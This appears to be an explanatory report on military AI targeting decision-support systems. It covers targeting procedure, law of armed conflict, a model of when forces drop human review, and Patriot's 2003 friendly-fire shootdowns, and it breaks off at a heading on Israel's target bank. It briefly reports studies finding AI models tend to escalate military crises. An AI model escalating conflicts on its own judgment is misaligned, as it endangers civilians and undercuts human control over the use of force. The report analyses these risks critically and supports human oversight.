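# Military AI decision-support systems and the pressure to automate further as error costs and operational tempo change

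## How a target is chosen, checked and struck

Targeting is how an armed force decides what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. The US manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target broadly as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. A target can be a bridge, a radar or a person. Calling something a target does not establish whether attacking it would be lawful, a warning that also appears in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

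Intelligence officers, planners and lawyers once did nearly all of this work by hand, but software now does a growing share of it. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and proposes options, such as targets, to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large collections of images, intercepted calls and other data. The best-known examples are the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, and Lavender and Habsora, which Israel has used in Gaza.

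People still approve the strikes that such software proposes. Operational tempo and error cost both affect how long they will keep doing so, and how carefully. *Operational tempo* is the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, here mostly the number of targets it strikes per day. *Error cost* is the legal, political, operational or material damage that a wrong strike does to the force that makes it, as that force judges it. Faster operations leave less time for each approval, while a high error cost gives a force a reason to keep the approval and take it seriously.

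### From intelligence to nomination

Suppose an armed group is assembling rockets in a workshop on the edge of a town, and the opposing air force wants to destroy the workshop. The evidence is scattered across drone video, satellite images, phone intercepts and perhaps an informant's report. Dense surveillance of a territory produces more than any staff could review. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a step-by-step account from a London defence think tank, first shows machine learning in use at this stage: models sort and clean the raw feeds, then pick out vehicles, faces, radio signatures or rocket launches for an analyst to examine. The analyst still decides what the pattern means, such as whether vans that stop at the workshop every night are carrying rocket motors or furniture. But the models have already filtered most of what the analyst sees, and that filtering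 is part of the judgement.

When the evidence looks strong enough, an analyst or a software system makes a *nomination*, which is a proposal to consider a person or object as a target. Under US procedure, the nomination starts an electronic folder. For a building, analysts record its location, its function, its most important parts, and the legal and operational information needed for a strike. Intelligence agencies outside the command may then vet the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made this vetting optional when human analysts still produced most nominations, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. Doubts raised during vetting do not restrict the commander's authority to strike.

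Next, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff validates the target by confirming that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fight. A valid target goes on a list, sometimes with restrictions such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list. A *target bank* is a stored list of approved or prepared targets that a force can draw on later.

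The workshop would normally go through this slow process, which the manuals call deliberate targeting. When a rocket crew appears on a road and will be gone in ten minutes, there is no time for that, so staff use dynamic targeting. They run through a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know the target in less detail before they strike it. According to RUSI, these strikes also leave less time to estimate the harm to civilians.

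### Identification and its errors

Before anyone strikes the workshop, the force needs *positive identification*. NATO describes this as reasonable certainty that an entity, known by its function and location, is a valid military objective. The staff must be confident that this is the building in the intercepts and that the group makes rockets there. A model can provide a probability, but people choose the threshold for acting on it. RUSI argues that they should also look for support from a different kind of source, such as phone signals or an informant. They have to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

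A higher threshold means fewer *wrong strikes* and more *missed targets*. In a wrong strike, the force hits a person or object that it had no right to attack, typically a civilian whom it mistook for a fighter. A missed target is a military target that the force fails to recognise and so does not attack.

Even software with low error rates can flag more civilians than fighters, because fighters are usually a small part of a population. For example, software might screen 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. If it recognises 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, it will miss 100 fighters and list 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so a reviewer who accepted every name would be wrong more than half the time.

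Errors also differ in whether they start in the model or in its data. A model error is a bad inference from sound data, as when an image classifier labels a drainpipe a launch tube. A data error is in the material the model reads. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic, even a flawless model will repeat the old label. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have been faulty historical data, and calls that a human error rather than a machine one. This is the paper's judgement, not an official finding. Better training may fix a model error, but a data error persists until somebody compares the record with fresh evidence. A reviewer who consults the same database as the model will see the same wrong label.

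### Estimating the harm

A *collateral damage estimate* is a forecast of the civilians a strike is likely to harm. The estimate depends on the weapon, so planners have to work on both together. They choose the type and number of munitions, the fuze and the aimpoint, a process the US services call weaponeering. For a guided bomb, the aimpoint is a measured three-dimensional coordinate. For the workshop, planners might compare a large bomb at noon with a smaller one at night, when the street is empty.

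Much of collateral damage estimation is calculation, and software has long helped with it. RUSI includes it among the targeting tasks that AI-enabled tools now perform or assist. People supply the assumptions, above all about who is in the houses nearby, and judge the result. In the US, normally only trained and certified staff make the estimate. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), British staff conservatively apply a method adapted from the US one and commission specialist modelling of the worst case where they see additional risks.

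A strike with a precise weapon can still have a high collateral damage estimate. RUSI uses "precision" to mean the likelihood that a munition hits its intended target, whereas a discriminate strike hits only that target. A 2,000-pound guided bomb can land exactly on the workshop and also kill the family next door.

The estimate informs the decision but does not determine it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

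### The rules behind the check

The law of armed conflict governs what a force may attack and how. The main written rules for targeting are Articles 48 to 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, though customary law binds both to its core rules and the US manual restates most of them.

*Distinction*, in Article 48, limits attacks to military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The workshop qualifies while the group makes rockets there, but may not once the group moves out. The US government reads the definition more broadly than its wording suggests, to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as well as those that directly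 serve the fighting. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Under Articles 50 and 52, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not serving a military purpose. This matters for software that outputs a probability, since a score of 70 per cent leaves a good deal of doubt. In 2021 the United States entered a reservation to NATO's doctrine on this point, arguing that customary law contained no such presumption and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to the treaty in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

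Under the rule of *proportionality*, in Articles 51 and 57, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The collateral damage estimate covers the civilian harm, but there is no measure of military advantage in the same unit. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a fixed number of expected civilian deaths. RUSI notes that such figures remain controversial. Officers can use a ceiling of this kind to decide when to refer a decision to a superior, but it doesn't establish that three deaths are acceptable for this workshop.

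Article 57 also requires attackers to take *feasible precautions*. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. NATO explains "feasible" as what is practicable in all the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. The duty therefore varies with the time and sensors available, so operational tempo affects what the law requires. Article 58 places a matching duty on defenders to keep military objectives away from civilians, but a defender's failure to do so does not release the attacker from its own duties. If the group keeps civilians in the workshop as shields, those people still count as civilians unless they join the fighting.

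### "Could we" and "should we"

A legal adviser applies these rules to the folder on the workshop and may ask for more intelligence, but the commander decides. During the Vietnam War, US commanders kept lawyers out of the rooms where officers chose air targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*; today lawyers see highly classified material and take part, to varying degrees, from planning through to investigation after the strike. Software can find the relevant rule or flag a nearby hospital, but RUSI thinks it unlikely that anyone has programmed the law into targeting models, because legal reasoning is too abstract and military lawyers distrust the idea.

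UK targeting involves a policy adviser as well as a legal adviser. In the wording of a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, the legal adviser considers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. Outsiders cannot easily check that wording against the UK Targeting Policy, because the Ministry of Defence released the policy in 2019 only in heavily redacted form, as Leigh Day's *Appeal against Freedom of Information refusal* (2021) records. The use of both advisers is well documented, however. The Ministry describes them as mandatory in targeting decisions, and its doctrine on legal support, *JDP 3-46* (2018), places both in the small core group around a joint commander.

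The commentary in War on the Rocks gives an example of a strike that passes the legal test and may still be a mistake. Intelligence has located a senior enemy commander in a compound in a crowded district. The identification is positive and the collateral damage estimate is within limits. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is talking to a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel. A strike would almost certainly end those talks and produce images that allied governments would struggle to defend. He is also about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. The policy adviser's job is to explain the political consequences to the officer who decides, before the strike.

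Such advice takes people and time. Officials and officers who spoke to the ministry's consultant doubted they could keep up the same scrutiny in large-scale, fast-moving combat, with fewer precision weapons and shorter deadlines.

### Approval, strike and assessment

The decision belongs to a commander with *target engagement authority*, the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target at a given level of risk. Commanders can delegate that authority, but under British doctrine they remain responsible. The UK generally sends independent legal support with any of its officers who hold this authority. The doctrine also requires a record of each decision and the reasons for it, and warns commanders that a court may later see their notes.

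The approved list often holds more targets than the force can strike in a day. Planners rank them, draw a line where the aircraft are likely to run out, and assign a weapon and a crew to each target above it. Software is good at this matching and can redo it in seconds when a sortie drops out. For the workshop, the result is an order giving a particular crew an aimpoint and a time. Identification continues until the moment of the strike. Controllers and crew watch for changes and must call off the strike if, say, the building turns out to be full of children.

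After a strike, analysts assess the physical damage, the munition's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Models can compare images from before and after the strike. They can also learn from the outcome, but only if somebody records it and feeds it back to them. RUSI warns that the same biases and errors will otherwise recur. Record-keeping is a weak point even in careful forces. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central register of civilian harm incidents or allegations, and dismisses most allegations for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating at the location. A force in that position has no reliable figure for its error rate, whether or not it uses AI.

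### What a direct link would change

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades. Some air defences detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, within narrow limits that people set in advance, and certain anti-ship missiles can pick out a vessel from a group. A guided bomb that flies to the workshop's coordinates is not autonomous in this sense, because a person chose the workshop.

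A human operator is *in the loop* when they must approve each strike, and *on the loop* when the system begins strikes by itself while they monitor it and can stop them. If the operator does nothing, a strike goes ahead only in the second arrangement.

A decision-support system normally has a human in the loop, since its output is a proposal. A *direct link* is a connection that passes a machine-generated target to a weapon without a person approving that target. Suppose the software that nominated the workshop sent the coordinates straight to an armed drone, which then attacked. The software's output would no longer be advice, even if its code were unchanged. The software would select the target and the drone would engage it, so together they would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Adding a supervisor with a stop button would put a human on the loop but would not change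 that classification.

The definitions don't cover the quality of an approval. An officer who has a minute for each of several hundred proposals, and approves them all, still counts as in the loop, though the officer's review may add little except delay.

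## When removing a human check pays, and when it does not

Reviewing a nomination prevents some wrong strikes, but it takes time, and the target can escape in the meantime. A force considering removing the human check therefore has to weigh the valid targets it would gain against the wrong strikes it would add.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a general method for such choices. The analyst estimates how often the person and the machine each miss a fault or raise a false alarm, assigns a penalty to each mistake, and picks the arrangement with the better expected result. The illustrative model below applies the same idea to targeting, using invented numbers.

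### A simple model

The model has five quantities:

- *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong.
- *k* is the share of those wrong nominations that review catches.
- *d* is the chance that review loses a valid target, because the target moves away or a reviewer rejects it by mistake.
- *V* is the value to the force of a timely strike on a valid target.
- *C* is the error cost of one wrong strike.

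Without review, the force strikes everything on the list, and an average nomination is worth (1−e)·V − e·C. With review, it is worth (1−e)·(1−d)·V − e·(1−k)·C. Subtracting the second from the first shows that dropping the check looks profitable when

(1−e)·d·V > e·k·C

The left side is the value of the valid strikes lost to review, and the right side is the harm from the wrong strikes that review prevents.

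Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, with e = 0.1, k = 0.8 and d = 0.2. Then 900 nominations are valid and 100 are wrong. With review, the force loses 180 of the valid targets and stops 80 of the wrong strikes, so removing the check is worthwhile if C is below 2.25V. A force would therefore drop the check if it judged the harm from a wrong strike to be twice the gain from a valid one, but keep it if it judged the harm to be three times the gain. The table shows how the result changes when one number varies and the others stay fixed.

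| Case | Valid strikes lost, per 1,000 nominations | Wrong strikes prevented | The check goes if C is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 180 | 80 | 2.25V |
| Targets escape more often (d = 0.4) | 360 | 80 | 4.5V |
| Software makes fewer errors (e = 0.02) | 196 | 16 | 12.25V |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors (k = 0.2) | 180 | 20 | 9V |

Fast-moving targets increase the pressure to remove the check because they raise d, which is high for a rocket crew on a road and low for a factory. When d is 0.01, review loses 9 valid targets and prevents 80 wrong strikes, so the check is worth keeping unless C is below about 0.11V. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip review of buildings, unless the force runs short of reviewers.

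Better software also weakens the case for review, and up to a point it should, because there are fewer errors to catch. But k may fall along with e. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 comparison of automation bias among West Point cadets and the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If e fell to 0.02 and k to 0.2, review would prevent only 4 wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations, and the threshold would be 49V.

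Staff can also lose their skill at checking when they stop practising. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that checks work with both human experts and an automated checker. With the best checker in their example, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, against 86.8 per cent with the weakest. But it also stops paying for routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors instead of 75 per cent. These figures come from a model, not from observed staff, but regulators in other fields already guard against the problem. Gan and Gan cite US nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. A military force could similarly have its analysts assess some targets without the software.

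### Why rushed review undermines itself

The last row of the table is troubling. The software and the targets are the same, but 80 wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations now get through review instead of 20. Yet the case for review is weaker, because the force still loses targets by reviewing nominations, and review now stops fewer wrong strikes. A force that gives its reviewers too little time can then cite their poor results as grounds for removing them.

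There is good reason to expect k to fall under pressure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of language models in military decisions, cites research by Cummings showing that high mental workload, time pressure and high stakes worsen automation bias. A force most wants faster approvals under those same conditions.

A quicker review saves some targets. In the model, the threshold depends on the ratio of d to k, so hurrying strengthens the case for the check only if it cuts losses by a larger proportion than it cuts detection. If hurrying halves d to 0.1 but lowers k from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 2.25V to 4.5V.

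Commanders may also misread a low rejection rate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 nominations. If 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of those, they reject 20 and let 80 wrong strikes go ahead. If 2 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch four fifths, they reject 16 and let 4 go ahead. The rejection rates are nearly the same, so a low rate is no evidence that the software is good unless somebody has separately measured the share of errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors in the queue.

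### The staffing limit

Suppose a force has 50 analysts who each spend ten hours a day reviewing the software's nominations, for a total of 500 hours. If the software makes 1,000 nominations a day, the analysts can spend 30 minutes on each, but at 5,000 a day they have only 6 minutes.

Growth on that scale is plausible. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary of the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting on Maven, describes US targeting growing from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports a still higher 2024 goal from the US Army's work with Maven, which was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a 20-person cell shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, although not every tactical decision is a strike.

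The figure of roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision in War on the Rocks comes from dividing a day by the thousand strikes widely reported for the US-Iran war. This is the average time between strikes. The time anyone spent on a given target could be much longer or much shorter, because many people can work in parallel and some targets may have been in a target bank for months. Judging how thorough the review was requires the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, as well as the number of targets.

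A force whose nominations have outgrown its reviewers can do one of four things: hire, strike less, check less or stop checking.

To keep spending 30 minutes on each of 5,000 daily nominations, a force would need 2,500 analyst-hours a day, so it would have to employ 250 people instead of 50. But forces buy decision-support systems partly to save staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a 20-person team at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They warn that such success may lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that judgement calls still need, because AI does not speed up every step equally. They also expect officers to spend less time cross-checking if they believe the system already cross-checks for them.

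*Striking less* means reviewing the best 1,000 nominations properly and leaving the rest. The force may lose little, since it skips only the targets it values least, but a commander has to hold back from striking targets the software has already found.

Checking less is easier than formally removing a check, because nobody has to announce it. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that overloaded officers will improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the software, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A force can gradually stop checking this way while its rules still call for a human in the loop. Hill and Gerras base this forecast on a few wartime anecdotes and conclude from it that human approval will not survive high-intensity war. The same forecast would also support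 limiting the number of nominations each officer receives.

A force can also review some nominations for longer than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 book on the oversight of AI systems, recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes and keeping individual approval for high-value decisions or vulnerable groups. A force with 500 analyst-hours could spend 30 minutes on each of 800 nominations in towns and still have about a minute and a half for each of the other 4,200. Similarly, in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that people involved in US planning expect to tolerate more error in a sea battle in the Pacific than in a city, because fewer civilians would be present. The main weakness of this approach is that nominations can be sorted wrongly. A clinic listed in a database as a barracks would get only a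 minute and a half of review.

### What lowers the error cost, and what raises it

A force rarely knows C when it decides. It expects some chance that a wrong strike will become known, and some penalty if it does. Both can change a good deal during a war.

Cheaper munitions lower the material part of C, since a wrong strike wastes less. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* describes how that war introduced "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Scarce missiles have the opposite effect, because a missile that hits the wrong building is no longer available for the intended target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* reports that the US Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk production after the Iran war, but says there is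 no evidence that decision-support systems caused the demand.

Looser casualty limits instead reclassify some civilian deaths from errors to accepted losses, so nobody inside the force has to answer for them. Israel's reported loosening of its limits in Gaza is one example. A government that believes it is fighting for survival may also give little weight to inquiries and trials after the war, and it will assign a higher V to every target.

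Errors are less likely to come to light when scrutiny is weak, and scrutiny can weaken quickly. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders about cutting the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). None of them wanted to abolish it, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, objected that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth still cut the programme from almost 200 people to around two dozen, and Central Command's civilian-protection staff fell from 16 to one.

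Around the same time, the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Hegseth that the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) had found that the department lacked the staff and capabilities to meet its legal duties.

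In the model's terms, the cuts lowered C, because fewer people remained to record and investigate civilian harm. Central Command's objection was mostly about e and k. Some of the same staff had helped document civilian life around targets and had argued against particular strikes. A force that treats such staff only as a source of delay will overlook the errors they prevent.

Civilian harm brought political pressure again after US strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, including children at the school in Minab. Eleven senators wrote to Hegseth linking the harm to the cuts. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about a third of the original number. ProPublica attributes the proposal to pressure from both Congress and the military, so outrage was not the only cause.

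Publicity had this effect in a country where legislators can question a minister. Alliances can strengthen it. War on the Rocks argues that restraint holds Western coalitions together, and that even a lawful strike can make local people stop cooperating with a force that relies on them for intelligence. A force that loses its informants will probably make more errors later. A commander who approves a bad strike may also suffer personally, by losing a career or going to prison, but the threat of prosecution will deter only commanders who think an investigation is likely.

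### The arms-race argument

The case for speed is stronger when the model includes an enemy. Suppose each side hunts the other's missile launchers. If one side removes its human check, its launchers can fire and move sooner. The other side then loses more targets during review, which raises its d from 0.2 to 0.4 and doubles its threshold. Removing the check may then look sensible to that side too, and if it does so, its faster launchers will put the same pressure on the first side. Both sides end up making more wrong strikes, and neither gains an advantage.

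Human approval is hard to observe from outside, so each side may remove its check because it fears that the other already has. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, states flatly that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people in strike decisions. A commander who believes this has a reason to speed up, whether or not it is true. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft on competition between states, notes a long literature in which competition leads to greater risk-taking, but says that too little research has examined what strengthens or weakens the effect.

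Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains the military benefit using the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes this cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* similarly argues that if an enemy's AI can turn a software flaw into a weapon in minutes, a defender who waits for a person to approve the repair will lose. That is convincing for many software repairs, but C is very different for an air strike because a mistaken strike can't be undone, as a mistaken patch often can.

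Official US policy makes speed a goal in its own right. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum Hegseth signed in January, declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI quickly, including fielding new models within 30 days of their public release, and does not tell commanders to approve strikes faster. But it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. With less testing, a force is less likely to know its e before deciding whether it can do without review.

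*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. It warns, however, that the competition could speed up warfare, cause a loss of human control, and lead states to skimp on testing because they believe they are in a race.

#### Escalation

Speed can also start or widen a war that neither side wants. If a system mistakes an exercise for an attack, a slow response leaves people time to notice the error. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that shorter decision times reduce the chances to de-escalate and let errors spread through later decisions. Manson adds that several studies have found that AI models themselves tend to escalate. The simple model has no term for these risks. Its C is the cost of one wrong strike in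 a war already under way, and it would be far higher for a strike that started a war.

#### Strikes and victory

The arms-race argument also assumes that V stays high as the number of strikes grows. Planners usually hit the most valuable targets first, so the five-thousandth is probably worth much less than the fiftieth, and the threshold for dropping the check falls with V. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon before hosting Manson's interview, recalls that the Pentagon mistook body counts for progress in past wars. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran in 38 days, but that count alone is a poor measure of what the strikes achieved. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* observes that few strategic bombing campaigns have won a war on their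 own. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* reaches a similar view of airpower, though it allows that airpower can have strategic effects.

This objection is much weaker for a launcher that is about to fire, where acting a few minutes sooner may save a city block, than for the long lists of buildings and low-ranking fighters that software can also produce.

#### AI as a reviewer

A force might avoid the trade-off by using AI to raise k without raising d. War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", software that challenges each nomination on legal, ethical and strategic grounds during the process. It could find a recent image that contradicts an old database entry, or warn that an ally has objected to similar strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also see ways for AI to reduce civilian harm, though they expect the overall effect to depend on how well leaders organise human oversight.

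*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a related design in which an officer and a software agent judge proportionality together, and the agent gives up autonomy as uncertainty grows. The result shows that the simulation's rules work together as intended, but it is not evidence from real staff. War on the Rocks concedes that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saves.

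### What the sum leaves out

A high V does not exempt a force from a legal prohibition. The force may not knowingly attack civilians even if the expected military gain exceeds the expected penalty, and it must do everything feasible to verify a target even when verification does not look worthwhile. A proper use of the model would compare only strikes and procedures that the law permits. The model may help explain why a force is tempted to drop a check, but it cannot justify doing so.

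C also does not measure the harm to the people a strike hits, because it counts civilian deaths only as much as the institution does. Suppose a force puts the cost of a wrong strike at 2V, while a fair account of the deaths would put it at 20V. In the starting case the force drops the check, although the fair figure would favour keeping it by a wide margin. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the US retreat from its civilian-harm procedures has left victims without access to repair and amends. When a force pays no compensation, victims bear more of the cost of its errors, and less of it appears in C.

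The model also treats each error as separate, but errors can be *correlated* because they share a cause. Suppose half of the wrong nominations come from an outdated database that the reviewers also consult. If reviewers catch none of those and 80 per cent of the rest, k is 0.4 and the threshold doubles to 4.5V. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcome in systems like these. They found that the contribution is often small even when the person has major functions, and single out decisions based entirely on automated information that the person cannot evaluate independently. A person in that position may still be blamed when the system fails.

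Human review can still have value when k is low, and giving the reviewer a fresh satellite image or a second source may raise k more than extra minutes with the same file would. Correlation also affects C, because one bad database entry or classification rule can produce dozens of wrong strikes before anyone notices. An ally or a court that might overlook a single error is less likely to overlook forty with the same cause.

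## Up to 2023: target shortages, early automation and its first costly errors

### Automatic fire in air defence

Air and missile defence was among the first fields in which armed forces let a machine begin an attack. An incoming missile may leave a crew a minute or less to respond, and it will land if a person takes too long to approve the shot, so *d* in the model is close to 1.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is a well-documented case of early automation. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its preset criteria unless the operator stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard,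 an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where tracks are much harder to identify.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles required too many steps too quickly for a person to take part in each one. Soldiers reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came away confident in the system. Hawley warned against this reliance on automation in a 1992 paper. The Army later cut crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them.

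### The two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot did its main job, ballistic missile defense, well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen, during 30 days in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

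The two lost aircraft accounted for 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, because there were so few real missiles. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the loss rate was only about one in 20,000. The same arithmetic applies to software that screens a large population for a small number of fighters.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The RAF inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found the criteria for that class far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq.

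The crew had about one minute to check the classification and very little information to check it against. Their equipment sent the aircraft an encrypted "identification friend or foe" query, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. A wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

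The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

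Patriot units then added a human check by putting their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This check failed on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

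Central Command's summary of its own investigation differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the summary's conclusion that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, since readying a launcher in automatic mode had the same effect as an order to fire. Nobody knowingly approved the shot if Hawley is right, but if Central Command is right, a person approved it because several stations agreed, although they were all making the same mistake.

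### How far the Army reversed course

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

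Here the harm from errors did reverse automation, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The people killed were from an ally and another US service, and the coalition could tell which of its own aircraft were missing. The Air Force also had the power to impose a remedy. Caution turned out to do no harm, because there was nothing left to shoot down. If Iraq had kept firing, the missiles that got through because of slow approval would have been a strong argument for giving the authority back.

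The system itself changed less than the rules for using it. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training, but it also said that heavy missile attacks would demand the largely automatic design. Hawley likewise accepts that operators could not keep up with a large salvo. He credits the Army with admitting that Patriot can be wrong, adding oversight of engagement decisions and teaching crews to question its classifications. However, training courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they had mastered the work. Tests of new software continued to produce errors like those of 2003.

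Some of the remedies did not involve Patriot's automation. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. Such checks lower *e*, the share of wrong targets, without reducing the time the crew has to decide.

### Israel's target bank

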